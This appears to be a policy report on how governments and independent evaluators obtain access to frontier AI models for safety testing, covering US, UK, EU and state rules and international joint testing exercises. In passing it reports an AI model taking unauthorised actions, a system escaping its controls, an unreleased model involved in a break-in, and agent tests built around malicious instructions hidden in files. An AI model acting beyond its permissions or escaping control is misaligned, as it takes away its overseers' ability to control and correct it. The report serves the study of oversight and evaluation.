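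*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Jake Taylor, 2026) proposes that the centre publish a "public tier" of tests alongside its classified ones, starting with fields like biological defence and child safety. Taylor, who helped set up the American effort in 2023 and now runs an AI company, argues that publishing the tests wouldn't help adversaries much. In cryptography, the methods that protect government systems are public, and experts trust them because anyone can look for flaws.

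The comparison with encryption works better for test methods than for test questions, because a question loses its value once a developer has trained a model on the answer, while an encryption method stays secure even when everyone knows it. The centre could get most of the benefit by publishing its methods and scores and keeping the questions private, which is close to what UK AISI does with its hacking tasks.

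### What private evaluators got in autumn 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. In *An update on independent evaluators*, the company compared them to examiners who work full time inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

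METR's first major report under these terms shows how much even a limited power to redact can matter. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could publish this conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main point, though they know that evidence was redacted and why.

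OpenAI's four outside groups have narrower access. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Tester | Publicly known access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Helpful-only models, filter prototypes and confidential safeguard details from some companies | Publishes "where possible"; detailed rules are secret |
| US centre | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards; filter prototypes from Anthropic | No public capability reports since June 2026 |
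| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | Work on the premises within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

No government is publicly known to have staff with access as broad as METR's at Anthropic. UK AISI's daily contact with Anthropic in 2025 came fairly close, but it covered only the company's safeguards. Jake Taylor considers the lack of embedded teams the main mistake of the early American effort. He writes that the government needed people working inside the companies but had "neither the funding nor the access" to put them there, and he thinks that is still true.

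Surprisingly, METR, a nonprofit, has obtained more access than two governments. One likely reason is that METR, unlike a government, can't fine a company, buy its products or pass what it learns to another agency. It also wants to study how Anthropic uses AI internally, which requires someone on site. The government testers have mainly wanted to know what an attacker could do with a model, and they can learn much of that from their own offices.

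Governments can still test models in ways a nonprofit would struggle to match. The American centre can do so in a classified setting, with people who know about real weapons and enemy operations. METR's staff can see more of the company, but they probably can't run tests like these. Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners leaves out the most important difference, which is that examiners work for the government and have a legal right to be in the bank, while METR is there because Anthropic allows it.

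### Can testers who depend on goodwill press hard?

Through voluntary access, British and American testers found weaknesses, and the companies fixed many of them quickly. A law could require a company to provide a model, but it would be harder to require weekly meetings, special versions built for the testers, or engineers who answer questions honestly and promptly. Companies may also share more with people they trust not to punish them for it.

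Voluntary agreements can also change quickly, which is an advantage because the most useful kind of access changes every year. The American centre renegotiated its agreements without waiting for Congress, and companies began giving testers filter scores and monitors' reasoning when these proved useful. A statute written in 2023 might not have mentioned either kind of information.

British ministers put particular weight on the institute's reputation. In June 2026 one told the House of Lords that developers respect it highly and that "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Good testers do offer something companies want, but despite its reputation the institute did not get access to Gemini 2.5 Pro or Mythos 5.1 before release. A company might value the institute's help with filters and still prefer to keep it away from a model that could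 cause trouble.

A company that can refuse tests could do so mainly when it expects bad results or is hurrying to beat a competitor. The models that governments test would then look safer than the ones they don't. Nobody has shown that companies do this, but the secrecy about which models governments receive would make it very hard to detect.

Dependence on developers might also make testers more cautious. A tester who needs access to next year's model has a reason to soften criticism or accept a week for work that needs a month. There is some public evidence against this. UK AISI reports that it has found major gaps in every leading model's safeguards, and it disclosed the unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 even though they embarrassed both Anthropic and the institute. Anthropic withheld the next version only weeks later, but there is no public evidence that it was retaliating. Even so, other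 testers could reasonably conclude that publishing an embarrassing report is risky.

Another government can also interrupt access that depends on a developer's goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Access took 17 days to return, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release tests, but conclude that it can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They suggest that it do more work that doesn't depend on the companies, such as setting standards for the firms that will test AI in British infrastructure. That would make the institute more secure, but it wouldn't show the government what the next frontier model can do.

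Parliament has had trouble examining the arrangement. In July, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked UK AISI for a meeting, and in September it complained that it had waited almost two months for an answer. After an AI system escaped its controls, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Narayan defended the voluntary system in August but wouldn't rule out legally requiring tests before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

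## What access can governments request or compel by law?

The European Commission can order a company to give the Commission's testers access to a general-purpose AI model, and can fine the company if it refuses. American officials have no comparable power. A presidential order of June 2026 only invites developers to give the government access to models that are unusually good at hacking, up to 30 days before release. Britain has no law on the subject. Most of these rules apply only once a company is about to release a model, so they do little about models that a company keeps for its own use.

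### The American order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Its third section, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for working with developers.

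The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning why. The benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, although NIST's testing centre could still examine it under the centre's own agreements. The order gives NIST only a consulting role, which is surprising given how much testing its centre had already done.

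Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer can also help choose those partners. Because 30 days is a maximum, offering three days would be within the order's terms. The order also doesn't define "access", which could mean a helpful-only model with fine-tuning or little more than an ordinary customer's account.

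In return, the order offers developers "appropriate" protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, safeguards against leaks by insiders, and limits on how agencies use the model. But its closing section rules out any new right enforceable in court against the government, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to rely on a contract or another law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that hackers might target federal systems that hold sensitive details of many companies' models. It adds that participating companies could face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests.

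One clause states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. The order therefore does not prevent a company from declining to take part and releasing its model anyway.

Some observers doubt that companies are free to refuse. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. A company that remembers this, or that sells to the federal government, may well feel obliged to accept an invitation. Still, if a company did refuse, officials would need a power from outside this order to stop it.

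### The unpublished framework

Constantin (2026) explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmark and thresholds are classified, while the framework that officials finished by 1 August is only unpublished. Even the companies that took part may not have a copy of the final text. The White House showed it to them at a meeting on 4 August but didn't let them scan or photograph it, so they are largely relying on memory.

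The public knows about the framework through people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. This sounds broader than the order, whose threshold concerns only hacking. One person told Axios that the government was basically relying on companies to know when they were making a new frontier model. That might work for the three or four leading developers, but a company just behind them could be unsure whether it was covered.

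The framework excludes open-weight models, which Nolan notes include the Chinese models that worry Washington most. This limits testing less than it might seem, because American testers can download those models once they are released, and Chinese developers would be unlikely to submit them early. Some American developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

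During a review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that keeps detailed logs of who uses it, and company employees would have limited access. It is unclear whether the environment belongs to the company or the government. It is therefore also unclear whether the government ever holds a copy of the weights. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release rather than early checkpoints, so testers would not be able to prepare on an earlier version.

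Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. A month after the meeting, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still didn't know who would get access to their models or how to approach the government. The final text also had no process for reporting incidents to the public.

The White House has since added a separate pact, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It focuses on internal controls and independent audits. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to deadlines, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring outside safety auditors, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety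 Control Deadlines* (2026). The pact gives officials no access of their own, because it is nonbinding and the auditors will work for the companies.

### One agency as judge of its own standard

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. Without an outside check, nobody with the right expertise could catch a mistake. A benchmark bug like the one that gave GPT-5.4 a score near zero on a cybersecurity test could let a dangerous model pass unnoticed, and outsiders couldn't find the error because the benchmark is secret.

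This slightly overstates the NSA's role, since the order tells the Treasury and CISA to help develop the benchmark. But the director makes the final decision, and the other agencies belong to the same administration, so none of them is an outside check.

The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as third-party assessors, with the agencies still making the final decision. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. They would probably be good at finding technical errors, but less good at resisting an agency that had already made up its mind, because they depend on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

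The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners". The order sets none, so a company that doesn't get early access to a model can't tell whether it was unqualified or just out of favour.

### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29–0 to send H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, to the full House. The bill would give NIST's testing centre a basis in law, so a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it with a memo. If both chambers haven't passed the bill when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

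The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would make the centre permanent but give it hardly any power. The centre could make voluntary agreements with companies for classified or unclassified tests, but would have no regulatory or enforcement authority. It could publish its evaluations, but would need a company's consent to publish information the company had supplied. No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity it concerned. Companies might share more as a result, but an official who learned through a test that a product was dangerous would have to establish the same facts some other way before regulating it.

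The bill authorises $20 million a year, twice the centre's current budget, and expires after five years. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said he supported a larger sum (Roll Call, 2026). Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed an amendment for $100 million but later withdrew it.

Much stronger bills appeared in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models:

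| Bill | Who would test | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block a model that fell short of government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Companies would need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |

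Only the SAFE draft would give government testers the access METR has at Anthropic, and it would make that access a legal right. It has one Republican sponsor, while the other two drafts have none. In September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

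### What the EU can compel

The EU AI Act already gives regulators a right to access models. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand the technical documentation that companies must keep, and any other information it needs to check whether they comply. It must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. Before the Commission makes a formal demand, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, which may make the demand unnecessary.

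Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the information it obtained under Article 91 wasn't enough to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can then request access through APIs, the interfaces that let software send requests to a model, or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

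The source code that runs a language model reveals little about what the model can do. That depends on the weights, which Article 92 doesn't mention. Its phrase "further appropriate technical means" is probably broad enough to cover fine-tuning the model or studying its activations on the company's servers. The Commission might argue that the phrase also covers a copy of the weights. The company could reasonably reply that a copy is disproportionate when the Commission could run nearly all the same tests without one. If the company challenged a fine, the EU's Court of Justice would make the final ruling.

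The Commission can appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel, to test models on its behalf. It will probably need to, because its AI safety unit is small and few people in it can be specialists in any one danger. The experts have to be independent of AI developers, which could rule out many of the people who know these models best.

A company that refuses access, ignores a request for information or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. A company competing closely with others might still prefer a fine years later to a delay now, so the Commission's power to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market is probably the stronger threat.

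The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Before the AI Office can test a model to check whether a company complies, it has to ask for information and find the answers insufficient. Early enforcement will therefore probably consist mostly of letters and documents.

The European power is much broader than anything in the American order in one respect, because it has no 30-day limit. The AI Office could test a model again a year after release, by which time better scaffolds or cheaper computing might have made it more dangerous. However, the Act doesn't require companies to submit each model for government testing before release, so the AI Office could easily see a model for the first time when customers do.

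### The Code of Practice

The EU relies mainly on companies to arrange testing before release. Companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that it does.

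Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are when the model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, and when the company searched early for qualified evaluators but couldn't find any. The second exception is understandable because there are few such evaluators, but a company might also be able to use it by offering terms that evaluators are unlikely to accept.

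Evaluators must get appropriate access to the model, along with information and time. For time, the Code gives a figure of at least 20 business days. Some outside testers have had only about a week. A full 30-day window under the American order contains about 21 business days, just enough to meet the Code's figure. But 30 days is the maximum requested under the order, whereas the Code's figure is meant as a minimum.

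"Appropriate" access is harder to check than a number of days. Charnock and colleagues tried to make such wording more precise with a scale from AL1 to AL3, but the Code doesn't use it. The company therefore chooses the evaluators and decides what access is appropriate, and the AI Office can object only afterwards. The office receives a report on the model's risks and how the company dealt with them. If the report seems to lack detail, the office can ask for more under Articles 91 and 92, and the threat of such a request may help outside testers more than the Code's wording does.

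### Britain

UK AISI has no basis in statute, and no British law penalises a company that stops giving it models to test. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in vaguer terms. In August 2026 the government refused to rule out compulsory tests, but this fell far short of proposing a bill and did not settle who would do the testing or what access they would have.

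Britain would also have less leverage over developers than the EU has. The leading developers are mostly American, so Parliament would have to attach the duty to selling or offering a model in Britain. A company that disliked the terms could release its model there late or not at all. Companies have more to lose by staying out of the EU because its market is several times larger.

### The American state laws

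Three states have passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will be the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

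California's law gives officials no right to test a model, and the other two laws don't appear to either. The laws give the public and state officials more information about companies, which helps them decide what to ask, but an official who doubted a company's account would have no access to the model to check it. The Illinois auditors may be better able to check, depending on how much access companies have to give them.

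### What triggers each rule

| Rule | When it applies | What officials can get | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Before a covered model goes to trusted partners | Access for up to 30 days | No penalty in the order |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Mainly once a model is on the EU market | Information; access through an interface or other technical means | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
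| UK practice | When a company agrees | Whatever the company allows | No penalty |
| California's SB 53 | While a company counts as a large frontier developer | Incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments | Fine, but only for withholding the reports |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Before internal or external deployment | Testing by government staff inside the company | The commerce secretary could block the model |

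Tying a rule to release makes sense if the main danger is misuse by customers, because customers can't misuse a model they don't have. Such a rule is also easy to enforce, since a release is public. But it doesn't cover the danger Apollo Research warns about, that a model does harm while its developer is still using it internally. An unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the break-in at Hugging Face.

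### Models that stay inside the company

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses thousands of copies for its own research, and submits it to the American government in June for release to trusted partners in July. The government would first see the model after five months of heavy use. If the company never planned to release it, the 30-day period would never begin. The company could still ask whether the model was covered, because the order allows this for models in development, but nothing requires it to ask.

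The reported limits on employees' access during a review would help a little. Nolan describes them as a sign that the company's staff might not be able to use a model freely while the government examines it. But the limits would last 30 days at most, and officials have asked for models that are nearly ready for release, by which point most internal use has already happened.

The European rules have a similar gap. They apply to models that a company places on the EU market. Under one of the Act's recitals, which guide how courts read it, a model used only for internal processes doesn't count as placed on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and people's rights aren't affected. A model that only sorts the company's own files would clearly be exempt. The status of an internal model that writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe, or generates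 the training data for the next public model, is much less clear. The Commission could argue that such work is essential to the product, and the company would probably reply that it could have done the work another way.

Of the laws already in force, California's comes closest to addressing developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months. Officials at least learn that the risk exists, but the company writes both the assessment and the summary, and an emergency office can't test whether either is right.

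In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked Senate leaders for compulsory, independent audits and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. The SAFE draft would have government testers do this work. It would also let the testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research.

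This would greatly extend government power, because officials would supervise a company's research as well as its products. Compliance would also be difficult to check, since a company can start using a model internally just by giving a few engineers a password. Evaluators based inside the company would be more likely to notice this than officials waiting to be notified. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect only 18 months later.

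## Can one government's evaluator share its access with another's?

There is no public record of one government's testers sharing their access to a closed model with another government's testers. Institutes have exchanged results and methods, and several have tested the same model side by side, but each seems to have gotten access through its own arrangement with the developer. Any government can download an open-weight model, so the difficulty is with closed models, especially unreleased ones.

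### The agreement of April 2024

The British and American governments came closest to promising shared access on 1 April 2024, when they signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes it as an agreement to test models jointly, "share research insights, share model access and enable expert talent transfers".

The official summary, however, doesn't include sharing model access. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluations, do research together, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a "publicly accessible model". They would also share information "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts". The summary covers only the memorandum's key elements, so the full text might contain more,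 but the US Department of Commerce also mentioned only a publicly accessible model when it announced the joint test.

Whether an evaluator can share its access probably depends most on its contract with the company. A company that gives a tester an account can restrict who uses it, and a memorandum between two governments can't change the company's terms.

Later events also suggest that the institutes never pooled their access. Britain already had promises from developers, although The Logic reported in 2024 that the British institute had had trouble getting access to their models. The American institute made its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. When both institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn, they ran "separate but complementary tests" and shared the results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The contracts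 are secret, so outsiders can't rule out a private exception that allowed sharing. Most likely, "share model access" described a hope, or meant that the two institutes would jointly ask the same companies for access.

### What sharing can mean

A government could share its access, or what it learned through that access, in several ways:

| What a government shares | What the rules permit | What has happened | Main obstacle |
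|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or login details | Only what the developer agrees to | No public case with a closed model | The developer's contract |
| Use of its own test environment | Probably allowed if the developer consents | Britain and the US planned staff exchanges; Singapore ran tests that Kenya wrote | Confidentiality terms and security clearance |
| A joint test in which each partner has its own access | Allowed | Tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1; three international exercises | Partners without a deal can't test unreleased models |
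| Results | Depends on contracts and classification | Joint British and American reports in 2024 | Trade secrets and the danger of leaks |
| Methods | Mostly up to the tester | Free testing software and a joint guide | Some methods would help attackers |

No government is publicly known to hold the weights of a leading closed model, so a tester usually has only a login to share. Sharing it secretly would be hard because the developer's servers record every request, and the company might notice traffic from an unfamiliar place or questions it didn't expect. It could then close the account, and the government that shared the login would lose access too.

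Letting a partner's staff work inside one's own test environment is safer for the developer than giving them the login. A British visitor to the American centre, for example, could write tests and read the results, then go home with knowledge of the model but unable to use it. This could be enough for many purposes, but the visitor would still need the developer's permission if the developer's agreement covers only the centre's own employees.

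A partner could also send its tests to the host to run. This requires even less trust from the developer, but more from the partner, because the host sees all the questions. A government whose tests contain classified information about a weapon might not accept that.

### Contracts, secrecy and export rules

Ordinary confidentiality agreements forbid the recipient to share information without written permission. If the test agreements do the same, UK AISI would need a company's consent even to describe an unreleased model to a partner. Companies do sometimes consent. When the American institute signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, it said it would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

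Trade-secret law reinforces these contracts. In the United States and the EU, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that let governments share its model freely could therefore weaken its case against a competitor that obtained the model. The US Trade Secrets Act also makes it a crime for federal government employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority.

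The EU's AI Office can demand access that most other institutes have to ask for, but the law restricts how it can use what it learns. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, including source code. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU where necessary, but only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. UK AISI and the American centre aren't regulators, so this exception may not cover them. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, warns that differences in legal mandates can make it harder for institutes to share data, particularly when some of them focus on national security.

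The Commission might find it easier to bring in a foreign tester. The Act's criteria for outside experts who test models for the Commission cover expertise and independence from AI developers, not nationality. In principle, the Commission could appoint someone from UK AISI, who would then use the Commission's access under the Commission's confidentiality rules. It is unclear whether a company would challenge this.

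Classification can prevent governments from sharing test results as well as access. If American testers examine a model in a classified environment, the US government has to approve the release of their findings to another state. Britain and the United States routinely exchange classified material, but the recipient normally needs the originator's permission to pass it on, so Britain couldn't freely share an American finding with Kenya or Singapore.

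Export rules could apply to the weights themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But in June 2026 the US government allowed only American citizens to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Under such a restriction, even a British visitor working inside the American centre might not be able to use the model.

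A developer can remove the contractual barrier by consenting, but it can't waive classification or export rules. A British tester of a closed American model might therefore need permission from both the company and the US government before sharing anything important.

### Three joint exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, avoided most of these problems by testing mainly open-weight models. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have published three joint exercises:

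| Date | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B (open) | School mathematics, reading comprehension and performance in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B (both open) in the language tests | Safeguards in ten languages; hacking | Singapore, Japan and Australia for languages; UK for hacking |
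| July 2025 | One closed and one open model for fraud and leaks; two open models for hacking | Agents' handling of fraud and sensitive information in nine languages; hacking | Singapore, France and South Korea for fraud and leaks; UK, EU and Australia for hacking |

The 2025 exercise used a closed model, but nobody had to share special access to it, since an ordinary customer account would have been enough. The exercises therefore show how well governments can coordinate their tests, but not whether a government can share a model its partners couldn't otherwise use.

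### Why testers got different results

The institutes got noticeably different scores for the same model in the 2024 exercise. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these results for Llama 3.1:

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

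In mathematics, the teams' results differed by more than five points, even though all of them had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams compared code and transcripts and traced the gap to token limits and to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text. Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points after the correction.

The problem with the reading test was that the teams measured the model under different conditions. The American team asked the model to reason before answering and spent more time refining its instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams used basic ones. None of the three scores was wrong, but a government that received only the British score could have concluded that the model was considerably weaker than the Americans had found.

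Sharing results without methods is therefore risky. Sharing is also harder for closed models. The teams found the mathematics problem by exchanging transcripts, and a confidentiality agreement might well cover such transcripts if the model were unreleased.

Testers who use the same method can combine their results. For example, if British and American testers each see no misbehaviour in 300 comparable runs, together they can rule out rates above about 1 in 200 with 95% confidence, where either could alone rule out only rates above about 1 in 100. Neither government could do this calculation from a one-line summary such as "we found no problem".

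### What local testers added

The 2025 exercises tested whether safeguards work in other languages, which a single government would struggle to check alone. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages, and Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with slightly different set-ups.

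Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, except on privacy, where they were weaker in English. In Kiswahili, the gap between the two models reached 31 percentage points in some categories. These figures came from one run per language and few reviewers, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

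A language model also graded the responses, and its verdicts differed from the human ones in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu cases. It often accepted responses that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one example, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model accepted the answer because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer thought the answer encouraged the user to run the test.

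Local knowledge could also reveal that a question was invalid. Canadian reviewers working on Cantonese noticed that one prompt about copyright involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping someone copy it there wouldn't break the law. A foreign tester could easily have missed this, even with full access to the model's weights.

In July 2025 the institutes moved on to testing agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe the tests in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*. Testers gave the models simulated tools such as email and file readers. Some tasks were openly malicious, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. A third group looked harmless but could expose private information, for example because two possible recipients had the same name. To pass an openly malicious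 task, an agent had to refuse it, but refusing a harmless task counted as a failure.

The agents did badly. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the closed model's best pass rate in any language was about 57%, and the open model's was about 35%. The two models that graded the agents disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases. The tasks and models differed from those in the February exercise, so these results don't measure exactly how much harder it is to make agents safe.

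For the hacking tests, British, European and Australian testers had learned from the 2024 discrepancies. They first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task and the same token limit. Each then varied different settings, so together they tried more than one institute could have in the same time. They also found that faults in the simulated computers had affected 13–40% of the tasks the models failed.

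### Who controlled the tests

Taking part in a joint exercise doesn't necessarily give a government the ability to test models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the role of every institute in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the exercises.

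Kenya's role grew between the two exercises of 2025. In February its staff reviewed responses in Kiswahili. In July they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and set the rules for scoring them. The automated graders were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were among the people best placed to notice the mistakes in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the grading.

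Adan and colleagues conclude that participants should get direct access to models and lead at least one part of each exercise. This would help institutes build skills, but lack of access can't be the whole explanation for Kenya's role, because Kenya could have downloaded both models used in the February language tests. It may have lacked the computers or staff to run them, or preferred to work on other things. The published reports don't show which. Canada had a similar role despite being a wealthy country.

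Sharing computing power may sometimes be more useful than sharing access, because a government can lend computers without asking an AI developer, at least for testing open models. Britain and Canada have already formed a partnership that covers computing resources for safety research, according to *AI Safety Institutes*.

### Models that any government can download

Testing is much easier when a model's weights are public, as the American assessment of GLM-5.2 shows. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, and the American centre finished its tests on 8 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that staff downloaded the weights and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers. This meant they didn't need Z.ai's permission or have to send their questions through its servers. They checked their set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

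CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release. Its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, it scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to develop an attack.

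Another government with enough computing power could repeat these tests of GLM-5.2, because the model's weights are open. To measure how far GLM-5.2 is behind the closed models, it would also need its own deals with their developers. CAISI tested Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview through their developers' interfaces, using versions that had the outer filters switched off and weren't available to the public.

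CAISI published the assessment on 17 July, a month after the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities. That instruction evidently didn't cover this Chinese model. Foreign governments may therefore continue to learn a lot from CAISI about Chinese models but much less about American ones.

Britain tested GLM-5.2 separately. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI used different tasks and also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's. The two results together are better evidence than either alone, and neither government had to give the other access to anything.

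On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than individual tasks. Overall, it estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large advances in April 2026, and UK AISI says its results can't be used to predict whether open models will match them as quickly.

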